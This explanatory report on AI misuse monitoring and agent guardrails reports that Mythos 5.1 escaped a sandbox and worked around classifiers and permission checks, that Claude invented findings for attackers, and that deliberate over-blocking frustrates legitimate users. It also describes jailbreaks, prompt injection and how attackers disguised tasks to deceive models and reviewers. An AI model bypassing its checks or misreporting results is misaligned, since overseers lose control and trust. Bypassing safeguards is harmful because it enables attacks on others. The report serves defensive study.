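A guardrail must allow or block a request within moments. Monitoring detects patterns in an account's requests and leads to an investigation. Investigators can wait for more evidence, which helps them avoid mistakes, but the misuse continues while they wait. Guardrails and monitoring can share tools. For example, a classifier that blocks a request can also flag the account.

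### From a log to a ban

Suppose someone steals a retailer's API key and uses it to attack a hospital with AI agents. To detect this, the provider first needs a log of the prompts, the model's answers and the tool calls it proposed. Automated systems flag signs of misuse in the log, then group the flags by account, because one question about passwords means little, but 200 in a night from an account that normally writes product descriptions warrants a closer look.

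A person then reads the flagged material. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

The reviewer decides what to do about the account. A customer who has misunderstood the rules may need only a warning, while an attacker who opened the account should lose it. In this case a ban would punish the retailer, which is also a victim, so the provider would do better to cancel the stolen key and tell the retailer. It can also tell the hospital and the authorities. The hospital needs to know because cutting off the attacker's API access does not remove the attacker from its network.

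### Why agents need monitoring across whole sessions

An administrator might ask an agent to list the computers on a network, check whether a password still works and sort a customer database. Each is a normal task, but on someone else's network the three together may be steps in a data theft.

A provider can see such a sequence if it all happens in one conversation. But an attacker's software can divide the work among many agents, each with its own conversation, and the provider then has to connect them. Anthropic said in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that it had no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions. It can do so in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it runs the product. Grouping requests by account is a cruder substitute, since a large customer's account may mix the work of thousands of people.

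Even a provider that can see the whole sequence has to know what to look for. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The median account used 16 techniques. The highest-risk account, which belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored 100 but used only 30. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its software let its agents chain the steps together without waiting for a person.

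A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would therefore have ranked this group alongside many lesser threats. Anthropic says it is developing signals to detect behaviour such as long autonomous sequences. But the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and the attackers it missed may behave differently.

### What agents on the API normally do

A provider needs to know what normal use looks like to recognise abnormal behaviour. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from its public API. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

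The figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex.

Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it differently from beginners. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do this in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks.

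These figures are more reassuring about accidents than about misuse. A human in the loop can stop an agent that is about to delete the wrong folder, but that human may be the one using the agent to commit a crime. The operators of GTG-1002 approved the main steps of their own attacks, so their agents would have counted as supervised. The 0.8% also comes from judging calls one at a time, which leaves out harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

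The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic released any Mythos-class model, so the share of long, unsupervised tasks may well have grown since.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly flag honest accounts. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts misuse the service, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 accounts and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

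In general, if a share *p* of accounts misuse the service, the monitor catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Reducing false flags improves the result much more than catching more of the guilty, which hardly helps. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
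|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The main reason for human review is that banning every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 honest customers, some of whom run their own products on the API, to stop 90 dishonest ones. But review is slow. At 20 minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about nine working weeks to check all 1,090, and attackers could continue until their flags were reviewed.

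Judging each request on its own makes false flags a bigger problem. Suppose each honest account sends 1,000 requests a month and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random. About 63% of honest accounts would then get at least one flag each month. If the provider investigated only accounts with five or more flags, it would investigate about 0.4% of honest accounts.

False flags tend to cluster on certain accounts. A professional security tester triggers many flags because his work looks like an attack, so grouping flags by account makes him look more suspicious. An identity check helps, since a reviewer who knows the account belongs to a company's red team can clear it faster. But the reviewer may also clear someone who has stolen the red team's API key.

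### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case that monitoring has uncovered is the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

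The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work and gave its agents small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people choosing the targets and approving the main steps. It based the estimate on the volume and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

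Several specialists doubted the estimate. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the attack as a hybrid of AI and human work, because chaining complex stages of an attack without human checks remains difficult. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but the AI's role in coordinating them alarming.

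The estimate is also weak because Anthropic could see only the use of Claude. It could not see work that the attackers did by hand on their own machines or with other tools, so it could easily have undercounted the human share.

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, CyberScoop reported. These are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders look for the same attackers. He complained that their absence made the account hard for outsiders to check, and that the techniques were all available off the shelf. Anthropic also benefits from a story in which its model is powerful and its monitoring works.

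When the provider noticed the attack matters more for judging monitoring than whether the AI did 50% or 90% of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the attackers went undetected long enough to launch their campaign, but it does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. By Anthropic's account, monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent the first break-ins.

### What later threat reports add

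Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the way of working it had described in GTG-1002 had spread to criminals, political activists and students. This report does include indicators of compromise for several groups, which partly answers Beaumont's criticism.

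One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware if they had. Another group, made up of Chinese speakers and including two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. It kept records across sessions so that its agents could resume a campaign where they had left off. Some of the agents' work continued while the operators were away.

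Attackers repeatedly use stolen API keys, which give them free use of a model and make their requests appear to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. In one break-in, they went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours, so an investigation that takes weeks is too slow to prevent such a theft. A seven-day limit on keys, like the one for Anthropic's vetted security teams, would have ended the three-week misuse much sooner.

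The report describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation, possibly because their guardrails and access rules worked. But Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for less than three months of the period, and the report can only include misuse that Anthropic found. Anthropic also chose these cases as the most notable, so they do not show how common such operations are.

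Guru and colleagues rated 33% of banned accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

OpenAI's reports cover a wider mix of abuse, including scams and covert political influence. The company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Neither company's reports can show what share of misuse monitoring finds, because a count of networks caught leaves out the ones missed.

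### What a provider cannot see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) concludes that attackers seldom limit their activity to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. In the October report, OpenAI had described an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos.

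The same thing happens within one provider when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts. Each account may look ordinary, so the provider has to find a link between them, such as a shared payment method or similar timing. Providers can also warn each other, as Anthropic says it does by sharing intelligence with industry partners, but only about misuse they have noticed.

The provider also cannot see actions on a customer's machine, so in its February study Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades its agents ordered took place. Customers are better placed to know what their agents did, so OpenAI advises its approved cyber customers to monitor their agents' actions and add human oversight for riskier work. This helps when an honest customer's agent oversteps its instructions, but it does not stop a customer who means harm.

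Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, including monitoring. The technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But Ansari considers them ready only against users of low to medium ability, and only where the company running the service cooperates. He rates none as adequate when a capable state runs the service itself.

### Privacy and the 30-day rule

Storing more data helps a provider find patterns of misuse, but it also reveals more about honest customers. Many banks, law firms and hospitals have therefore arranged zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but cannot compare it with earlier ones.

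On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable models listed in its *Covered Models*. The company now keeps prompts to these models and their answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The change did not affect its older and less capable models.

Anthropic argued that its systems can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. The GTG-1002 case supports this, at least on Anthropic's account of how it found the group, but it doesn't establish how long the company should keep the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for a 30-day retention period in particular. A shorter period would miss slower attackers,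 while a longer one would leave more confidential material to steal.

Regulated companies mostly accepted the reasoning but still could not use the models. If another company holds a bank's data, the bank must notify its clients and rewrite contracts. Lawyers must follow rules about who may read privileged material, with no exception for a reviewer at Anthropic.

Anthropic had warned that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as the journalist Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company had also warned of real risks to its business if competitors did not do the same.

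In September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The public beta began in late November. EFS keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. Software scans them for signs of attacks, stolen credentials or agents that exceed their instructions. When it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the case contains neither prompts nor answers, so the team looks those up in its own storage. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the data behind it.

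The customer still has to keep the records for 30 days, so "zero data retention" now means only that Anthropic keeps none. An employee whose prompts contain something private may not care much which company stores them.

EFS gives the review to people who know more about the account. In the base-rate example, a customer with 10,000 accounts would have about ten false flags and one true flag. Its security team can check 11 flags in an afternoon and, unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, can ask a colleague whether a test was authorised. But somebody has to staff the queue, and a team that sees ten false alarms for every real one may stop looking closely.

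The arrangement works less well when the customer is malicious. If criminals set up a company that qualified for EFS, they would receive the detailed warning. Anthropic would have its own alert, and its real-time classifiers would still check every request, but its investigators could not read the conversations to learn what was happening or whom to warn. A campaign that used keys stolen from five customers would also be hard to piece together, since each customer would hold part of the evidence. And if attackers used the retailer's stolen key against the hospital, the retailer would have to decide whether to tell the hospital.

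Anthropic tried to limit these risks by restricting who is eligible. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it also promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable models until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready. In November, it extended a similar exception to Mythos 5.2 for eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention. Anthropic therefore temporarily went without records it had called necessary on some of the customers with the loosest guardrails. Vetting made it unlikely that these customers were criminals, but someone else could still steal their API keys.

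OpenAI is working on the same problem. In August it began testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without the prompts or answers. The data stays with the customer, or with OpenAI under keys the customer controls. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from itself even while its technology processes them. The company would then depend entirely on automated systems to detect misuse, and its staff could not check whether a flag was one of the 8% that are right.

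## How guardrails on agents work

Guardrails act while the agent is working, and they address three hazards. A malicious user may ask for help with an attack. Hostile text may redirect an honest user's agent, which is called prompt injection. For example, a web page may hide an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The agent may also make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder.

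Each layer of guardrails handles some of these hazards better than others, so providers and developers combine several.

| Layer | Who controls it | Hazard it mainly addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Provider | Malicious users, and partly hostile text | Disguised requests and false claims of permission |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Provider | Malicious users | Disguised requests, and harm that looks like ordinary work |
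| Fallback to a weaker model | Provider, though API customers choose whether to use it | Malicious users | Harm that the weaker model can also do |
| Checks in the agent software | Developer | Hostile text and agent errors | Any action that has no check attached |
| Approval prompts | Developer or user | Hostile text and agent errors | Actions that a person approves without understanding them |
| Sandboxes and limited permissions | Developer or user | Hostile text and agent errors | Harm inside the permitted area, and flaws in the sandbox |

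### Refusals trained into the model

Providers train their models to decline dangerous requests. This layer is part of the model's behavior, so it needs no extra software. It can be strong against plain requests. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol declined about 98% of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests even after the company removed its outside checks.

Trained refusals do much worse when people disguise what they want. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried attacks designed to get past a Claude model's training. Without further protection, the model refused only 14% of them. The two percentages come from different models and subjects, but the disguise probably explains much of the gap.

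A model also has to rely on what the user tells it, because it cannot check claims such as a security tester's permission to attack a server. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Vetted customers are more likely to be telling the truth, but a thief using their API key could make the same claim.

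Training can also help agents resist hostile text. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection test.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks whether a request or an answer is harmful. It runs on the provider's computers alongside the main model. It can block a request before the model answers, or monitor the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway.

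Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic then has the examples translated and reworded so that the classifier learns to recognise the subject, not just particular phrases. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

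A classifier has more material to check when the model is an agent. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the user's messages. A programmer can therefore trigger a block by having the agent open a file someone else wrote.

But these classifiers mostly look for dangerous subjects. A hidden instruction to email a spreadsheet to a stranger mentions neither weapons nor software flaws, so it may look like office work. Deleting the wrong folder also looks like ordinary work.

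### How classifiers performed in tests

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting the model that gets past its guardrails on nearly all questions in a subject. To earn up to $15,000, participants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

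That prototype refused many more requests than later versions. For everyday use, Sharma and colleagues built a less restrictive system, which refused over 95% of automated attacks in testing. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation to produce answers. These modest increases were measured on the less restrictive system, but the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype. Anthropic has since reported that a participant in a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults, found one universal jailbreak.

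A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer that looks innocent by itself can look harmful beside the question. Reading both with a capable classifier takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in two stages.

The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model already computes while it writes. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

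final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged about 50.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a bypass as serious if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight weapons questions.

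| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious bypasses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

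The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The new design's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. Anthropic reports a larger fall, 87%, because it compares the new rate with the original 0.38%.

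The evidence that the final system is more secure than the older design is encouraging but limited. If it were no better, testers would have found about four serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the designs protected different Claude models and the questions changed during the research.

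All of these systems can be bypassed. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that has no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bypass can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues examined two attacks that reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. An attacker who cannot recognise a wrong answer would gain less from such a model, but other bypasses may reduce accuracy less.

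The testers also tried to extract written answers to questions about weapons, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that takes hundreds of steps inside a computer network. SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing before launch produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which also has cybersecurity classifiers.

### The safety margin

A provider has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful). An online shop programmer's request for help with a crashing checkout page scores 5. Her next request, to search the shop's payment code for security flaws, scores 45. An extortionist's request for software that locks a company's files until it pays scores 95.

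If the provider blocks everything above 70, the programmer gets both answers and the extortionist gets nothing. But the extortionist might disguise his request so that it scores 55 and passes. Lowering the limit to 30 would stop him, but it would also block the programmer's search for flaws. The scores are invented, but they show why a provider might knowingly block honest requests.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Because it wanted to offer the model's other abilities widely, it accepted that the larger margin would frustrate users.

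In July Anthropic explained where the margin lies by dividing cyber work into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as extortion software, which it aims to block entirely;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or testing break-ins, which it also aims to block on Fable 5;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available models can find, much of which it blocks as part of the margin;
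- benign uses, such as debugging or repairing a known flaw, which it blocks only by mistake.

The boundary between the two kinds of dual use is hard to apply. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, while allowing it to find easier ones. But how hard a flaw is to find isn't known until it has been found, so nobody can tell from the programmer's request which kind a search will turn up. Anthropic has since allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which avoids much of this problem.

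In June, Amazon researchers found a bypass that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass reached only into the margin and did not unlock anything specific to Fable 5.

If so, the margin worked as intended, because the first work to get through was work that other models could already do. However, Anthropic was judging its own guardrail and had an interest in restoring a suspended model. It reports that CAISI also examined the guardrails and found them extremely strong. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses.

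Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A provider can later narrow the margin if its classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic did for biology in August.

### Fallback to a weaker model

A provider can have another model answer a flagged request. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can still pass cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5. A programmer whose search for flaws looked suspicious still gets help, but from a less capable model with its own guardrails.

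Falling back to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. It does little against an attack that the weaker model could also support, and it does nothing to prevent an agent's own errors.

In Anthropic's apps the switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off, but API customers have to ask for it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without fallback, the customer's software receives a normal response, marked as a refusal, rather than an error message. An agent that checks only for errors could mistake the empty answer for finished work.

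One flagged step can affect the rest of a long task. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids repeated blocks, since the agent resends the flagged text with every request. But a customer who chose Fable 5 for a day's work may get much of that work from Opus, and has to read the model name in each response to find out.

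Anthropic originally planned to keep one restriction invisible. According to Fortune (2026), the company disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page safety report that it would quietly weaken the model's help with developing advanced AI. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's results, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within days Anthropic apologised and promised a visible fallback instead.

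An invisible guardrail makes it harder for attackers to learn where the limits are, because they receive no warning. But an honest researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the idea, the code or the guardrail is at fault. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. His objection has some force because this guardrail also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic's documentation describes the category as help with developing competing AI models.

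### Checks in the developer's software

The layers described so far mainly evaluate text, but a developer can also add checks on what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes three kinds of automatic check in the company's Agents SDK. Input checks examine a user's request, output checks examine the final answer, and tool checks examine a particular tool call and its result.

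Where the developer puts a check determines what it examines. Suppose a shop's support agent passes a complaint to a second agent, which issues a refund, and a third agent writes the reply. The input check runs only on the first agent and the output check only on the last, so neither examines the refund. To catch a refund of £5,000 on a £50 order, the developer has to attach a check to the refund tool.

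A check can finish before the agent starts, which delays the agent, or run alongside it. If it runs alongside, the agent may already have done some work by the time the check fails.

The SDK can also pause a task so that a person can review an action. When the agent proposes an action that needs approval, the SDK records the proposal without carrying it out and saves the state of the task. The developer's application shows the proposal to somebody, who may answer hours later, and the task then continues from the same point.

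For security testing, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed target and action with the written scope of the test. If the check times out, the software should refuse the action. Such a check could have stopped the bank's agent in the earlier example before it reached the supplier's network, if every route to that network passed through the check.

### Approval prompts and sandboxes

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls in Codex. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can change. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask before acting.

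A sandbox limits what an agent can do without having to recognise bad intentions. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, by default the agent has no network access and the operating system usually confines it to the current project. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to send files to a stranger, the connection fails. The agent can still ruin files inside the project, because it must be allowed to edit them to do its work.

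Sandboxes can have flaws too. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited one to read files beyond its permitted area. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Its monitoring also caught the model working around classifiers or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks switched off, in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases are a good reason to keep permission settings where the agent cannot change them.

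An approval prompt lets a person use knowledge that the software lacks. For example, a programmer may know that a folder called "old" contains the only copy of last year's accounts. But prompts work only if people read them, and people who see too many stop paying attention.

### A run under Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a system of the same name that keeps the sandbox but gives most approval decisions to a second agent, the reviewer. If a programmer again asks Codex to repair a program that fails a test, the sandbox lets Codex read the program, edit a file and rerun the test, so the reviewer does not see these steps.

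The test still fails because a software package is missing. Downloading the package requires the network, which the sandbox blocks, so Codex asks for approval. The reviewer receives the exact command and a short record of the task, including the programmer's messages and relevant tool results, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, it can approve low-risk actions, or riskier ones that the user has clearly authorised. Here it approves the download, and the command runs.

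Next the agent finds that the test needs a database password, and proposes to search the programmer's home folder for one. Auto-review's policy blocks searches for passwords, so the reviewer denies the request and the command does not run. Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to try to get the same result another way. The agent can continue with a safer method, such as a temporary database with a made-up password, or stop and ask the programmer.

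Codex interrupts the agent after the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. The programmer can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that out of 10,000 agent actions in OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

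Seven denials do not show whether the reviewer catches dangerous actions, because there may have been very few to catch. OpenAI therefore tested it on artificial cases. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have transferred data by mistake, weakened security or done something irreversible. It did better against prompt injections, stopping 99.3% of those that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data.

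OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. Auto-review is meant to replace a person approving each action, and that person could make the same mistakes.

### Which layers a customer can leave out

API customers choose their own agent software, so they decide whether to include tool checks, approval prompts and a sandbox. OpenAI warns that applications built on its API or Agents SDK "don't automatically inherit Codex Auto-review". Even in Codex, users can choose a full-access mode that removes the sandbox.

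Customers cannot leave out the provider's layers, because the model and its classifiers run on the provider's computers and every request goes through them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers and Mythos 5 without them, and customers could not turn one into the other by changing their own code. Someone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its trained refusals, but Ansari points out that controls outside the model can still work afterward.

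An attacker who rents a model will write software without checks, so only the provider's layers can stop the attack. To guard against the agent's mistakes, an honest customer relies mostly on layers that the provider can impose only where the tools run on its own machines. Otherwise, the provider can make these layers the default or require them by contract, but it cannot directly see whether customers use them.

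This matters most for vetted security teams, because providers loosen their own guardrails for them. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to switch Codex from full access to Auto-review and has changed the defaults in its apps to help, but in August it did not require the switch.

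## What guardrails cost in usefulness

To block more harmful requests, a provider usually has to block more harmless ones too. Whether it should block a given request depends on the chance *p* that the request is harmful, the loss *B* from blocking a harmless request, and the harm *H* from allowing a harmful one.

### When blocking is justified

If the provider allows a request, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it blocks the request, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is the better choice when the expected harm is larger than the expected loss, which is the case when

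*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If allowing a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. That includes a request the provider is 99.9% sure is harmless.

| Harm *H*, as a multiple of *B* | Block when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
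| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

As with open access, the answer depends heavily on the size of the harm, which nobody can estimate reliably. If a request has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, someone who thinks *H* is 100 times *B* would allow it, while someone who thinks *H* is 10,000 times *B* would block it.

A guardrail can therefore be worthwhile even if a high share of its blocks are mistaken. In the earlier monitoring example, only about 8% of the flags were right. Blocking every request flagged by a classifier with that record would still be worthwhile if *H* were more than about 11 times *B*. Banning the flagged accounts would need a much larger *H*, because an honest customer loses far more from a ban than from one blocked request.

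*H* should again include only the harm that the block prevents. According to Anthropic, the bypass Amazon found in Fable 5 gave access only to help that other models already offered, so blocking it would by itself have prevented almost no harm. The reason to block such requests is the safety margin described earlier.

Falling back to a weaker model lowers *B*. If Claude Opus gives an honest user 90% of what Fable would have given, *B* falls to a tenth, and the threshold falls from 0.01% to about 0.001%. The provider can then justify blocking many more requests. But the weaker model may also help an attacker. If it gives him half of what he wanted, the block prevents only half the harm, and the threshold rises to 0.002%.

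The formula also explains why a provider might treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. In the earlier example of 10,000 people who wanted help with exploits, 1% were criminals before vetting and about 0.06% afterwards. If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, the threshold is 0.1%, so the provider should refuse the unvetted group and help the vetted one. *B* also varies between people. A hospital's security team loses much more when refused help during a break-in than a student does when refused help with an exercise. If the team's loss is a tenth of the harm a criminal could do with the same answer, the threshold is 9%.

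These costs fall in different proportions on providers and on everyone else. A provider loses revenue when it annoys an honest customer, while most of the harm from an attack falls on strangers, so it has a reason to block too little. But one well-publicised attack could damage the company far more than it damages the victim, which is a reason to block too much.

### Why agents suffer more than chats

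A mistaken block in a chat affects one answer. An agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one task, and any of them can trigger a block. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share *q* of harmless requests, independently of each other, the chance that it interrupts a task of *n* requests at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Harmless requests blocked | 1 request | 20 requests | 200 requests | 1,000 requests |
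|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

If refusals were independent, a refusal rate of 0.1% would interrupt nearly one in five agent tasks that each take 200 requests, though it would hardly bother someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions. The most efficient weapons classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic, which under the same assumption would interrupt about 10% of such tasks.

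The interruption can also outlast the blocked request. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation that falls back to Opus stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the classifier blocks 0.1% of requests and each task takes 200 requests, the weaker model would end up doing about 9% of all the work. Switching back may not help, because the text that triggered the block is still in the conversation and can trigger it again.

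In practice, mistaken blocks cluster in certain projects. Most projects never trigger one, but a project that contains a file full of attack code may trigger one every time the agent resends the conversation. For a given average rate of mistaken blocks, clustering interrupts fewer tasks but interrupts each of those more often. A developer who maintains a password manager might be blocked every day, while a developer of card games might never notice the guardrail.

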